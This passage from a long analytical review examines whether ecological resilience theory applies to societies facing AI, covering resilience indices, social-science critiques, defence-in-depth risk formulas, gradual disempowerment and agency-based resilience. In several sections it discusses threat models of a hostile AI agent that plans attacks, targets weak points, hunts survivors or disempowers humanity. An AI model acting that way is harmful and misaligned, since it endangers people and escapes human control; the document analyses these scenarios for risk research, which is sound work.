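Measuring resilience answers much of the objection that the term is vague, but only within a single framework. Readers of the Australian assessment can see which country it concerns, which attacks it covers and what counts as coping, and they can dispute each choice. The word "resilience" still means different things in different indices, as the conflicting results for Mobile County show. An overall score can also bring the vagueness back, because a total of 67.5 hides a judgement about how much emergency response matters compared with lasting reform.

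The falsifiability objection is harder to answer. The claim that an index identifies counties with lower losses can be tested, and the Baseline Resilience Index for Communities failed that test. But its designers had not named the outcome that its scores should predict, so they could reply that they were measuring something else, such as recovery. COVID-19 researchers could also choose the date, the death estimates and the adjustments after the pandemic had started. Many of their choices were sensible, but a prediction written down in advance would have been more convincing.

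These scores also do not measure the distance to a threshold. Unlike the lake equation, a national score that combines hospital beds with GitHub accounts has no point at which the regime changes. Indicators could help show that AI is weakening a particular capacity, but they could not establish the critical threshold in Kasirzadeh's hypothesis.

Researchers can use ordinary technical failures to test the narrower claims without waiting for an AI disaster. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines and police, at a cost of more than a billion Australian dollars. Because many organisations received the same update, a researcher could have compared how long similar ones took to recover and checked whether those with better resilience scores beforehand recovered faster.

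Simons and colleagues propose a test that compares companies' coverage with databases of AI incidents, but it could have the same problem as the early COVID-19 studies. Companies score higher on two of the indicators if they log what agents do and disclose incidents. Companies that do both will find and report more failures, so the best-prepared ones may appear to have the worst record. To avoid this, researchers could use incidents that customers or outside investigators discovered, and compare how long each company took to contain them.

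## Do ideas from ecosystems carry over to societies facing AI?

Holling developed his ideas by studying fish, insects and forests, and many social scientists doubt that those ideas describe people. Even a resilience score that predicted disaster losses perfectly would not show that a society behaves like a lake. If the doubters are right, findings about lakes are not evidence about a country under pressure from AI, however carefully someone defines and measures its resilience.

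### The case from social science

Olsson, Jerneck and colleagues (2015), in *Why resilience is unappealing to social science*, set out to explain why social scientists may feel detached from resilience research. They began by sorting definitions of resilience into four types. Some writers use the word to mean bouncing back from a disturbance, while others include transforming into something new. Writers in either group may use the word neutrally or assume that resilience is good.

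Olsson and colleagues traced the friction between natural and social scientists to six groups of concepts. A lake and a society differ on each of them:

| Concept | In a lake | In a society facing AI |
|---|---|---|
| System ontology (what kind of thing the system is) | Water, fish and algae affect each other whether or not anyone calls them a system | "The information ecosystem" is partly a way of grouping people, companies and laws |
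| Boundary | The shoreline, or the land that drains into the lake | A model's developer, data centres and users may be in different countries |
| Equilibria and thresholds | The same clear state can return | Laws and technology keep changing, so there may be no earlier state to return to |
| Feedback | Works the same whatever people believe | Often works through what people believe |
| Self-organisation | Patterns arise without a plan | People design many of the rules, and some have far more say than others |
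| Function | What a species does, such as eating algae | What an institution is for, which people dispute |

Some of these differences are manageable. Lakes don't have obvious boundaries either, since the phosphorus comes from farms well beyond the shoreline. Analysts choose a boundary and defend it, and they can do the same for AI. Feedback that depends on people's beliefs is a bigger problem. If a regulator announces that the banks' AI systems are close to failing, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, or the banks may repair the systems and prevent it. Publishing a forecast about a lake doesn't affect the lake in this way.

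Two of the same researchers, Thorén and Olsson (2017), looked more closely at what counts as the system in *Is resilience a normative concept?* They define resilience as the ability of a system S to absorb a disturbance D while keeping some property I. Suppose floods drive a coastal community inland. The community has collapsed if the property is living in that place, but it may have adapted if the property is the ties between its members. Researchers have made both kinds of judgement about real migrations, and some have even described the exodus from the American Dust Bowl as an adaptation.

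The Sámi, an indigenous people of northern Europe, are another of their examples. If being Sámi mainly means herding reindeer, resilience is low, because outside economic interests have reduced access to grazing land. If it mainly means speaking a Sámi language, resilience is high, because governments recognise the languages and more people are speaking them.

The same thing can happen with AI if a local newspaper dismisses its reporters and fills its pages with AI-written summaries of press releases. The newspaper still comes out every morning, so it is resilient if I is a daily paper. But if I is independent reporting on the town council, the newspaper has collapsed, and its circulation figures would not show this.

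Thorén and Olsson conclude that anyone applying resilience to a society faces a dilemma. One option is to claim that the society has a single correct description, which makes its resilience a matter of fact but requires a strong assumption about what societies are. The other is to accept that several descriptions are valid and give reasons for choosing one. They admit that ecologists also make choices, as Holling did when he picked simple predator-prey models and lakes with clear boundaries. But ecologists can often settle such choices by convention, and people are less likely to agree on a convention about what matters most in a society.

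### The comparison with functionalism

The word "function" is especially problematic because it recalls functionalism, a school of social theory that lost most of its following in the later twentieth century. Functionalists such as the American sociologist Talcott Parsons explained institutions by what they contributed to keeping society going. A functionalist might say that schools exist because a society needs its members to share values. Critics replied that a useful effect does not explain why an institution exists, and that the approach made conflict look like a malfunction. Olsson and colleagues see a similarity in resilience theory, which also describes systems that organise themselves to keep performing their functions.

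The complaint about explanation has force because no process as far-reaching as natural selection gives a society the institutions it needs to survive AI. Birds and mammals regulate their temperature tightly because ancestors that did so left more offspring. An analyst who expects a society to correct AI harms because it needs to do so repeats the functionalists' mistake. Kasirzadeh's talk of weakening "self-correction" avoids this mistake only if it refers to specific work by people, such as judges hearing cases and journalists checking claims. An analyst can then ask whether AI is making that work harder.

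Functionalism may also be less outdated than the comparison suggests. Giordano (2023), in *The reconstruction of the functional method*, notes that recent research in several areas of social science questions whether it is obsolete. Giordano also separates functional theory from functional method. A researcher could compare unemployment insurance and family support as two ways of helping people who have lost their jobs to AI, without claiming that either exists because society needs it. The idea of "function" is harmless when used this way, as it is in much AI policy.

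Olsson and colleagues also found that resilience theory is used much more often in ecology and environmental science than in five social sciences. The literature was large enough to notice. Hahn and Nykvist, whose work appears in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Who's got the power* (2017), assessed 798 papers on resilience, adaptability and social-ecological systems from 2001 to 2015. But low use is weak evidence that a theory is wrong for societies. Baggio and colleagues found that resilience papers mostly cite work in their own field, so social scientists may have rejected the theory or never read it.

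### The reply from resilience researchers

Resilience researchers responded to the criticism. *Expanding the contribution of the social sciences to social-ecological resilience research* (Stone-Jovicich, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) describes a "social turn" over the previous decade and introduces a collection of papers that continue it. One paper combines resilience with field theory, the psychologist Kurt Lewin's account of how people's perceptions and surroundings together shape their behaviour. Another studies fish farming using two established social theories, one about who controls land and other resources as farming changes, and one about how new technologies spread. A team studying the bushmeat trade in Tanzania had local people help build its model, including the judgements about which outcomes were desirable.

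The collection also includes work based on actor-network theory, which treats things as well as people as participants in events. This work covers rice growing in Indonesia and kiwifruit in New Zealand. The theory is controversial even among social scientists, but it might suit AI agents, which act but are not people.

These papers answer the criticism that resilience research has no room for social theory. They do less to show that ecological theory explains societies, because most of them use social theory to explain the social part of the system. An ecologist can still contribute to the study of a fish farm, which is partly an ecological system. A hospital network or an election has no comparable ecological part, only the social part that social scientists were already studying.

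Liu and colleagues go further and call for a unified theory of network resilience covering ecosystems, living cells, societies and infrastructure. They describe a method that reduces a large network to one equation, similar in form to the lake equation, and predicts the point at which the network collapses. Such methods need an accurate map of the connections and a description of how the parts affect each other, which is feasible for some ecological networks. In a society, people change both the connections and their own behaviour when they see trouble coming, so the equation may be out of date by the time anyone needs it. *The need for general adaptive capacity*, which applies the theory of complex adaptive systems to resilience, acknowledges a risk of misunderstanding when social scientists borrow ideas from mathematics and computer science.

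Olsson and colleagues prefer pluralism, in which each discipline keeps its own concepts and contributes what it does best, partly because some theories are incommensurable, meaning they lack common terms in which to compare them. For AI in fisheries, pluralism would mean asking an ecologist about fish stocks and a sociologist about who owns the boats and the software. Stone-Jovicich and colleagues come fairly close to this view. They object to giving social scientists a mere "service" role, and they welcome approaches that challenge resilience thinking. The two groups still disagree about whether resilience should be the framework that everyone contributes to.

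Pluralism creates a problem for governments, which have to divide one budget between proposals from ecologists and sociologists. They need a way to compare the proposals, but it doesn't have to come from ecology.

### Disturbances that plan

Olsson and colleagues were writing about sustainability, where the usual disturbances are droughts, storms and overuse. Some AI risks also differ from these because the source of harm can plan. A human attacker can study how a system recovered last time and wait until it is close to a threshold before attacking again, and an AI agent might be able to do the same. Ecosystems do contain opponents that adapt, such as insects that evolve resistance to a pesticide, but they adapt over generations and without knowledge of the defender's plans.

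In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) use the term "agency risk" for a threat in which a deliberate actor, human or machine, tries to reach everyone. They note that such an actor may get past humanity's last defences more easily because it can anticipate and respond to people's survival plans.

A safety margin measured against random faults can badly overstate the protection against an opponent who plans. The hospital with ten separate departments closes if four are down at once. Suppose an attacker has four stolen passwords that belong to random employees. The chance that they open four different departments, and so close the hospital, is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent, because two passwords often open the same department. Another attacker sends phishing messages to one department until somebody there gives up a password, and then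 moves on to the next. That attacker also ends up with four passwords, but closes the hospital every time, even though the network is the same.

Attackers can choose their targets, which limits what anyone can learn about attacks from accidents. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 is good evidence of how quickly organisations recover from a fault, but it didn't single out those with the worst backups, as an attacker might. Deliberate targeting also complicates the ecologists' advice to value diversity. If a country's hospitals run ten kinds of software, an attacker who has found a flaw in one kind can't use it to disable them all. But an attacker who needs only one way in, perhaps to steal records, can search all ten for the weakest.

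Unlike forests, people can also plan their defence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend making sure that a disaster cannot disable the response to it, for example by not keeping the plan for a power cut on computers. Comparing societies to ecosystems may therefore lead analysts to underestimate both societies and their enemies.

### Events that happen once

Holling could study six past budworm outbreaks, and Carpenter and colleagues could disturb one lake while leaving its neighbour alone. Nobody can study a catastrophe that ends civilisation in either way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that human extinction has no precedent and that researchers therefore lack data.

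Several years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the chance of an unrecoverable AI catastrophe were 5 per cent every year. The chance of getting through ten years without one would still be about 60 per cent (0.95^10), compared with 100 per cent if the risk were zero. Ten safe years are therefore less than twice as likely without the risk as with it, and should only modestly reassure someone who began unsure whether the risk was zero or 5 per cent a year.

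Repeated small disturbances can also protect an ecosystem. Frequent small fires keep fuel from building up, and surviving patches reseed the burnt ones. Small AI incidents might similarly help societies by prompting institutions to fix weaknesses, which is why the Singapore researchers recommended learning from them. This should work for fraud and common cyberattacks, where next year's incidents will probably resemble this year's. It is less likely to work for an AI system with abilities that no earlier system had.

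Even familiar events can combine in new ways. The deadliest accident in aviation history happened when two planes collided on a runway. The airport was congested with traffic diverted by a terrorist attack at another airport, so planes could not use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the case to show how one disaster can disable the defence against another. It supports one part of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, that harms interact. But the surviving airlines and airports could study the collision and change their procedures, which nobody could do after human extinction.

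### What if nobody survives?

Resilience, in any of its meanings, requires that something persists or recovers. David Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal's Mila laboratory who also runs Evitable, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, objected on this basis to a survey about the cognitive, emotional, social and ethical capacities people should develop to be resilient as AI changes their lives. He answered that the questions seemed to assume humans would still exist.

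He expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years unless something changes, and thinks human extinction could be more likely than not. It might come quickly through a rogue AI, or gradually as people lose control of their institutions. He concludes that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct", and that the main priority now is an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

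Taken literally, the sentence is conditional, and few people would dispute it, because a retraining scheme can't help anyone after humanity is extinct. But the scheme still has value if humanity survives. If the chance of extinction were 60 per cent, the scheme's expected long-term benefit would be 40 per cent of what it would otherwise be, which is much smaller but still worth having. The scheme might also help people in the years before the catastrophe.

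Krueger's case for putting a ban first depends on a stronger claim, that other measures cannot lower the risk of extinction far enough. He says these measures may reduce the risk but "not to an acceptable level", though his essay is only a few paragraphs long and does not argue for this in detail. Work on lesser catastrophes may also help against extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, argues that a civilisation able to handle pandemics and nuclear risks would be far better placed against a threat of extinction, because it would have more resources, better coordination and more practice in spotting new dangers. That is plausible for slow threats, but these advantages would help less against a rogue AI that acted within days.

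### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer a way to quantify this disagreement. They describe three layers of defence against extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or preventing a long-term recovery. Societal resilience to AI is much broader than their "resilience" because it also includes detecting an outbreak early and containing it.

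They write the probability of extinction from a threat as p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that the threat gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then becomes a global catastrophe, and e is the chance that the catastrophe then leads to extinction. The figures below are invented.

| | c | g | e | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that someone made with help from AI | 20% | 25% | 2% | 0.1% |
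| AI agent that tries to kill everyone | 20% | 90% | 90% | 16.2% |

Halving any one of the three numbers halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which number people can halve the most times with the money they have. Subtracting the same amount from each number can lower p by very different amounts. For the AI agent, cutting c from 20 to 10 per cent lowers p to 8.1 per cent, while cutting g from 90 to 80 per cent lowers it only to 14.4 per cent.

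They also argue that a large enough budget should be split among all three layers, because each successive improvement to the same layer usually costs more. Suppose the first halving of any layer costs $1 billion and the second costs $2 billion. Spending $3 billion on prevention alone halves c twice and leaves a quarter of the original risk. Spending $1 billion on each layer halves all three once and leaves an eighth. With only $1 billion, it would make sense to spend it all on one layer.

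But they make an exception when a number is close to 100 per cent and very hard to reduce. For example, a large asteroid would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe if it hit, so money for response would be mostly wasted. Krueger in effect holds that superhuman AI is like this. If g and e would stay near 90 per cent whatever anyone did, only prevention could make much difference, and the formula would support his priorities. Under the formula, his case for a ban therefore depends on whether anything can stop a dangerous AI once it has started causing harm.

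The formula can mislead if someone estimates the layers separately. Suppose the next powerful AI system is equally likely to be clumsy or highly capable. The clumsy one has a 10 per cent chance of getting past prevention, a 10 per cent chance of then causing a global catastrophe, and no chance of causing extinction. For the capable one, the figures are 50, 90 and 90 per cent. Averaging each layer gives 30, 50 and 45 per cent, which multiply to 6.75 per cent. The true risk is half of 50 × 90 × 90 per cent, or about 20 per cent, which is three times as high. The averages understate the risk because the same ability helps a system get past every layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' definitions avoid this error, since g and e apply only to threats that have already passed the earlier layers. But an official who asked three departments for separate estimates could easily make the error, as could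 anyone who assumed that the layers of safeguards Bengio and colleagues recommend would fail independently.

The formula also covers only extinction. Krueger fears, in addition, that people could lose all power over their future, which might happen while billions of them are still alive. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such outcomes aside unless they eventually lead to extinction. They do mention that losing an important social ability, such as the ability to adapt to new circumstances, might lead to extinction after hundreds or thousands of years. Strong courts and an independent press could be part of prevention against such a slow loss. Krueger's objection is therefore weaker against work on institutions than against lessons in coping, at least for the gradual route to extinction he describes.

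### Which AI risks resemble ecological ones?

How much an analyst can borrow from ecology depends on what is causing the harm and whether there are earlier cases to learn from.

| AI risk | Does its source adapt to defences? | Earlier cases | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farms planting one variety on AI advice | Pests evolve but do not plan | Many | Most of the theory, including thresholds where ecologists have found them |
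| Faults in software that many organisations share | No | Many | The value of diversity and spare capacity |
| Fraud and cyberattacks using AI | Yes | Many | The same, if someone tests it against a planning opponent |
| Pandemic that someone made with help from AI | The attacker plans, while the virus only evolves | Natural pandemics | Models of spread, and the value of isolation |
| Slow loss of jobs, trust and self-correction | Companies and politicians adapt to rules | Partial ones, such as earlier automation | Questions to investigate, but no evidence of a threshold |
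| AI agent that tries to kill or disempower everyone | Yes | None | Very little |

Ideas from ecosystems carry over best to farming, forestry and fishing, which are partly ecosystems. They are a less secure basis for Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, which covers the slow loss of jobs and trust. Lakes are only an analogy for that loss, and the evidence would have to come from social science. Her trigger is a cyberattack, which someone could time for when society was weakest. This makes the danger greater than in the lake, where the storm arrives at random, but it also means analysts cannot use the lake equation to calculate how large the trigger must be.

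Advice to isolate can hold for one AI risk and fail for another. *No Place to Hide?* (2026) compared places by their resilience to nuclear war, pandemics, large cyberattacks and other global catastrophes, and found that none was resilient to all of them. Australia did best across the widest range, and islands that grow their own food had advantages, though even Australia would need international trade. Distance protects an island from a virus because the virus depends on travellers to carry it. Distance may not protect an island from an AI agent looking for survivors, which could use the same comparison to decide to search islands first.

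## Does resilience thinking favour keeping things as they are?

Ecological ideas carry over best to farming, forestry and fishing, but even there resilience can be the wrong goal. Walker and colleagues define it as the capacity to absorb disturbance and reorganise while keeping "essentially the same function, structure, identity, and feedbacks". A single-species plantation that grows back unchanged after every storm is resilient by this definition, and so is a dictatorship that survives every uprising.

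Critics say that the definition of resilience treats persistence as success, that calling a system resilient disguises a value judgement as a description, and that people use the idea to defend existing institutions. Answering one of these complaints may not answer the others, since people can misuse even a neutral definition.

### A murky lake can be resilient too

Nothing in the definition makes persistence good. In the lake equation, the murky regime has a resilience of its own, which anyone can calculate in the same way as for the clear regime. As phosphorus builds up and h falls from 0 to −0.3, the clear regime loses resilience and the murky regime gains it:

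| | h = 0 | h = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear regime, distance to threshold | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Clear regime, recovery rate | 2.0 | 0.86 |
| Murky regime, distance to threshold | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| Murky regime, recovery rate | 2.0 | 2.8 |

A team that began measuring after the lake had turned murky would see resilience rise on both measures as the pollution got worse. To restore the clear water, a manager would have to reduce that resilience.

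A harmful regime can persist despite attempts to change it, which researchers call undesirable resilience. *Towards a bridging concept for undesirable resilience in social-ecological systems* (Dornelles, Boyd and colleagues, 2020) gives antibiotic resistance, invasive species and chronic poverty as examples, along with the Australian coal industry, whose influence on unions and governments helped to make climate policy ineffective. In another example, multinational companies acquire farmland in many countries so that bad weather or a financial crash in one won't interrupt the food supply. This makes the supply chain more resilient, but it can also make food insecurity more resilient among the small farmers the chain excludes.

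Some harmful regimes are much harder to leave than others. Dornelles and colleagues call lock-in "hard" when strong social and environmental pressures hold a system in place and the shift would be very difficult or impossible to reverse. In "soft" lock-in, the pressures are weaker and there is less hysteresis. An office that depends on one supplier's AI software is probably in soft lock-in, because it could switch at some cost.

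Resilience thinking can recommend change. Its theorists call the capacity to leave a regime transformability, and they count the Zimbabwean ranchers who gave up cattle for wildlife as a success. In *Resilience Thinking: Integrating Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability*, Folke, Carpenter and colleagues (2010) want society to explore deliberately transforming systems that threaten the resilience of the Earth as a whole.

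But in that argument, people change a smaller system so that a larger one can persist. Few would object to closing a coal mine to keep the climate stable, but they might object if an official used the same reasoning to break up a village for the sake of the national economy. Resilience theorists can use transformability to discuss change, but they still have to decide what to keep.

### Is resilience a normative concept?

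Thorén and Olsson use a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams to assess the complaint about hidden values. Some words, like "good", give people a reason to act without describing any particular state of the world. Others, like "electron", only describe, and some, like "courage", do both. Being courageous is therefore never bad in itself, even if it leads to harm. Thorén and Olsson argue that resilience is unlike courage, because resilient democracy is good and resilient oppression is bad, which makes "resilience" a descriptive word by this test.

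Resilience is a descriptive concept only once someone has settled what has to persist, a property Thorén and Olsson call I. Their example is a study of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina that collected 98 variables thought to affect resilience. They worked out that a city that did best on those variables would have residents who were young, healthy, well educated and English-speaking, and who owned a house and a car.

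The variables may well be accurate, since people with cars and savings probably recover faster from a hurricane. But a city could then raise its score by replacing its poor residents with richer ones. That would count as success if I is a functioning city on the same site, but as failure if I is the welfare of the people who lived there before the storm. The analyst cannot choose between these definitions of I by measurement.

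The choice is more contentious when the disturbance results from somebody's decision. The *Arctic Resilience Report* of 2016 praised the people of Kiruna, a Swedish mining town, for their willingness to move as the mine required. Critics replied that responses the report called resilient could equally well be the collapse and subordination of communities. Thorén and Olsson observe that people usually see adapting to storms and droughts as politically neutral, but that adapting to mining or logging can be highly political. AI is more like mining than a storm in this respect, because companies choose to release it and governments choose to allow it.

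Some conservationists have worried about the same problem in policy. Newton (2016), in *Biodiversity Risks of Adopting Resilience as a Policy Goal*, warned that the concept is ambiguous, hard to measure and open to misuse. Sinclair (2016), in *Getting the Best out of "Resilience" as a Conservation Policy Goal*, takes up Newton's concern that even well-meaning people might come to prefer ecosystems that are stable in a degraded state. Sinclair defends resilience on the grounds that it encourages policymakers to think deeply about ecosystems, even when it is poorly defined. That helps only if they consider which state they want the ecosystem to be in, since an official could also think deeply about how to keep a degraded forest as it is.

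### What researchers and officials do with the idea

Whether people use resilience to defend the existing order is partly an empirical question. In *Are adaptations self-organized, autonomous, and harmonious?*, Hahn and Nykvist (2017) tested a closely related criticism, that resilience researchers portray adaptation as a process in which a system organises itself and nobody's goals conflict. They assessed 183 papers from 62 journals, published in 2011 and 2012, when the strongest criticism of the field was appearing.

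In 51 per cent of the papers, adaptation was something a system did by itself, while a third described people adapting deliberately, with their own strategies. Fifty-nine per cent of the papers used the concept normatively, and a third used it descriptively. Hahn and Nykvist found no evidence that the field in general assumes harmony. Researchers tended to take conflict for granted without spelling it out, and they often called an outcome "desirable" without referring to any policy document or explicit standard.

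The Stockholm Resilience Centre reports that of the 798 papers in Hahn and Nykvist's wider search, 198 (about a quarter) mentioned "transform" in the title, abstract or keywords, and 44 mentioned "power". The search cannot distinguish authors who wanted a transformation from those who mentioned one in passing.

Critics who accuse the whole field of ignoring conflict are therefore wrong, but half the papers did leave out people's intentions. Hahn and Nykvist had ties to the Stockholm Resilience Centre, a leading institution in the field, so it would be useful for independent researchers to repeat their coding. The pair propose defining adaptability as the capacity of actors to avoid "what they regard as undesirable regime shifts". Under this definition, an author has to name the people whose judgement counts, which raises questions about power.

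Dornelles and colleagues compared how often researchers write about resilience and about its harmful side. They searched nine research areas for "undesirable resilience" and nine related terms, such as "lock-in", "path dependency" and "social trap".

| | 1970–1999 | 2000–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on resilience | 830 | 17,505 |
| Papers using any of the ten terms for its harmful side | 490 | 4,256 |

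Dornelles and colleagues found that the number of papers on resilience grew 21-fold, while the number on its harmful side grew only about ninefold. The terms for the harmful side also cluster in particular disciplines, so an economist who studies path dependency may never come across an ecologist's work on social-ecological traps. But these counts are weak evidence of bias, because an ecologist who wants to break the resilience of a murky lake may just write "resilience", and the paper would then be counted as one on resilience rather than on its harmful side.

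Reviews of journals also provide little evidence about governments. *The Dark Side of Resilience* (Mahdiani and Ungar, 2021) quotes the United Nations' 2009 definition of disaster resilience, which includes "the preservation and restoration of its essential basic structures and functions". The UN later added "transform" to the list of verbs but kept the part about preservation. After a flood, the definition would cover sensible goals such as restoring the water supply, but it would also cover restoring a segregated school system as it was.

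Mahdiani and Ungar also describe a "resilience paradox" that other researchers found with climate change. People who feel less distress after extreme weather may be less motivated to act on climate change. Coping well can therefore help preserve the conditions people have to cope with, although this finding concerns one kind of disaster.

Resilience researchers often argue that farms growing one crop should change because they are fragile. In *The Resilience Mandate*, an essay on the politics of the concept, Calo replies that these farms have long withstood shocks with the help of fertiliser, pesticides, exploited labour and political support. They may never collapse as the adaptive cycle predicts. The same problem affects arguments against AI in farming that rest on the trade-off between efficiency and resilience that Galaz and colleagues described. If AI-run monocultures turned out to recover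 quickly from disease, that argument against them would fail, but the smallholders they had displaced would be no better off.

### Which state should survive AI?

For many AI risks, it is easy to say what to preserve. Almost everyone wants hospitals to stay open during a cyberattack, for example. Deciding is harder when AI changes the institutions themselves, because an institution may keep running after it has stopped serving people.

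*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI suddenly seizing power. David Krueger, who objected that resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct, co-wrote the paper.

The argument starts from two sources of human influence. People exercise some influence openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and have some because institutions need them. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have some reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI can do the work more cheaply, that reason weakens, even if nobody intends any harm. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they depend less on taxes and are often less accountable to their citizens.

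The losses could then reinforce each other. Companies that earn most of their money from AI could use it to shape public opinion and the law, and new laws could make it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues think this could become practically irreversible. In the political part of their scenario, as Jedlička summarises it, an AI-run bureaucracy governs effectively but gives people no way to participate democratically.

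A society where AI does most of the work might be extremely resilient, which makes it a hard case for anyone who treats resilience as a goal. As an invented example, suppose human labour accounts for 60 per cent of a country's output, and output falls in proportion when people stop working. A pandemic that keeps half the workforce at home then reduces output by 30 per cent. If AI takes over until human labour accounts for only 2 per cent of output, the same pandemic reduces output by 1 per cent.

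By most measures of economic resilience, that is a huge improvement. But the cost of a strike by half the workforce would also fall, from 30 per cent of output to 1 per cent. The economy becomes resilient to its workers' demands for the same reason it becomes resilient to disease, so a high resilience score would be bad news for most people.

A score that included infant mortality or hospital beds would give a better picture, but perhaps too late. Those figures could stay good for years if the state kept providing for people out of habit or generosity. They would get worse only when the state stopped, and by then people might be unable to make it resume.

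Resilience theory can describe this danger if the analyst chooses the right property, I, to preserve. An analyst who chose economic output would report improvement throughout, because resilience by that measure has risen, but one who chose people's ability to change the institutions that govern them would find that the old regime has given way to one in hard lock-in. Thorén and Olsson's point about values therefore has practical consequences for AI.

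*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* makes weakening resilience part of its definition of gradual loss of control, but its example comes from a scenario of gradual disempowerment, where the system that replaces people may not be weak at all. Someone who applied the definition would look for growing fragility and could overlook an economy that was becoming steadily more robust. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis could lead to the same oversight, because it treats the catastrophe as a collapse, and nothing needs to collapse in the case Kulveit and colleagues describe.

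Jedlička's complaint that gradual scenarios leave out opposition applies to Kulveit and colleagues as well as to Kasirzadeh. He argues that people respond to how they interpret a technology and what they expect from it. Fear of very powerful AI might therefore cause mass protest or political upheaval before the technology arrives, a break he calls a "social singularity". Such opposition could come while strikes and votes were still effective.

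That is a good reason to doubt that events will follow the path Kulveit and colleagues describe. It is a weaker defence of resilience as a goal, because the possibility of a society that is resilient and bad for people is enough to refute the idea that more resilience is always better.

### Adaptive and agency-based resilience

Individuals may face a version of the same problem. Tauchnitz (2026), an ethics researcher at the University of Lucerne, described it in an essay for *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, the Elon University expert study that Krueger also responded to. The essay distinguishes adaptive resilience from agency-based resilience. Adaptive resilience means staying functional under pressure, recovering quickly and adjusting to new conditions. Agency-based resilience is the capacity to "evaluate, contest and reshape the conditions one is adapting to".

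Tauchnitz thinks people need both the ability to cope with disruption and the ability to object. A society that only adapts may look stable while it drifts towards control and inequality, and one in which people contest everything but cannot cope with disruption may exhaust itself. The particular worry about AI is that it could strengthen people's ability to cope while weakening their ability to object.

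Tauchnitz suggests two ways this might happen. People who let AI decide what is relevant or believable get less practice in judging for themselves. And AI that removes everyday frustrations may also remove the anger and unease that lead people to demand change. Suppose a government's benefits form asks intrusive questions and is so badly designed that thousands of people complain. If AI assistants learn to fill it in, claimants get their money and the complaints stop. Officials then have less reason to fix the form or reconsider the questions.

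The essay contains no data on whether this is happening. The closest evidence is the resilience paradox in climate research, where less distress was associated with less motivation to act. AI could also have the opposite effect, since an assistant can draft appeals against decisions as well as fill in forms. A researcher could compare benefits offices before and after claimants begin using such assistants. Faster payments would indicate better coping. If wrongly refused claimants also appealed more often, AI would have helped them contest decisions too, and Tauchnitz's fear would be mistaken at least for those offices.

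Agency-based resilience includes the power to overturn a system, while Holling's resilience is a system's capacity to persist. Using one word for both invites the confusion that critics of vagueness complain about, and "agency" alone would be a clearer name for the first. The distinction is still useful, because many surveys and training programmes could record that people were coping well with AI but not whether they could still object to it.

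### Room to transform and room to refuse

AI resilience frameworks usually include only a little about transformation. Bengio and colleagues list four functions, leaving out the UN's "transform". The prototype of the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* counts transformation as part of adaptive capacity, so a country that could redesign its institutions would get no separate credit for that ability. Simons and colleagues added an indicator for transformation, but the defensive tools it covers would mostly help existing institutions survive.

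Refusing to use AI gets even less attention. Bengio and colleagues use "resisting" to mean withstanding harm from AI, not declining to use it, and none of their measures for job losses would slow automation. Zaremba's definition takes widespread use of AI for granted, since its purpose is to let society gain the most from the technology. Simons and colleagues come closer, with an indicator for the uses a company rules out, but the company makes that decision, and the people its agents affect may have no say.

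This omission matters little in a framework with a narrow purpose. A hospital, for example, can store backups without a theory of social change. Another part of AI policy can also cover refusal, as prevention covers Krueger's proposed ban. The omission matters more when officials use a resilience assessment to decide whether to adopt AI. If they ask only whether society could cope, a good score becomes a reason to go ahead even if people don't want the technology.

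Kulveit and colleagues do consider refusal. They propose measuring how much influence people still have and limiting how far AI replaces them. But a country that kept people in jobs that AI could do more cheaply might fall behind its competitors, and its government would be under pressure to relax the limits.

Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. Hysteresis complicates this image, because walking back may be much harder. Suppose a tax office replaces its assessors with AI. If it decides in the first month that the system is unfair, it can rehire them. Ten years later, most of them have retired, nobody has trained successors, and the tax code has grown too complicated to administer by hand. The office is still formally free to refuse AI, but it could no longer collect taxes without it.

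A resilience framework could include this without abandoning its usual methods. Analysts could estimate how long an institution would need to resume its work without AI, and test the estimate in regular exercises. The same figure would indicate how well the tax office could survive a failure of its AI system and whether switching the system off by choice was still a practical option.

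## Does a systems view leave out power?

If a tax office could still switch off its AI system, someone would have to decide whether to do it. The managers who save money with the system, the company that sells it and the taxpayers it assesses might want different things, and some would have more influence over the decision than others. Critics from geography, anthropology and political ecology (the study of how political and economic power affects people's use of nature) say resilience theory tends to leave out such conflicts because it treats a whole society as one system with one function.

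Cote and Nightingale made this case in *Resilience thinking meets social theory* (2012). They thought conventional resilience research tries to establish the facts so that it can model the system. They wanted researchers to begin with disputes over knowledge and ask "whose resilience we are concerned with, and to what end". They also thought resilience research was repeating an old mistake from the study of natural hazards, which had concentrated on the physical shock and neglected the political and economic reasons some people were vulnerable to it. Someone who studies only the river, for example, will not learn why the poorest families live on the flood plain. But Cote and Nightingale still valued resilience as a way to bring disciplines together, as Matin, Forrester and Ensor note in *What is equitable resilience?* (2018).

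Fabinyi, Evans and Foale (2014), in *Social-ecological systems, social diversity, and power*, trace the problem to habits in the field's most cited texts. Researchers tend to assume that people's knowledge and livelihoods are mainly about the environment, to assume that members of a community want the same things, and to use "resilient" as praise. Fabinyi and colleagues accept that relying on the best-known texts may simplify a literature that has become more varied.

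### Pigs and land in Melanesia

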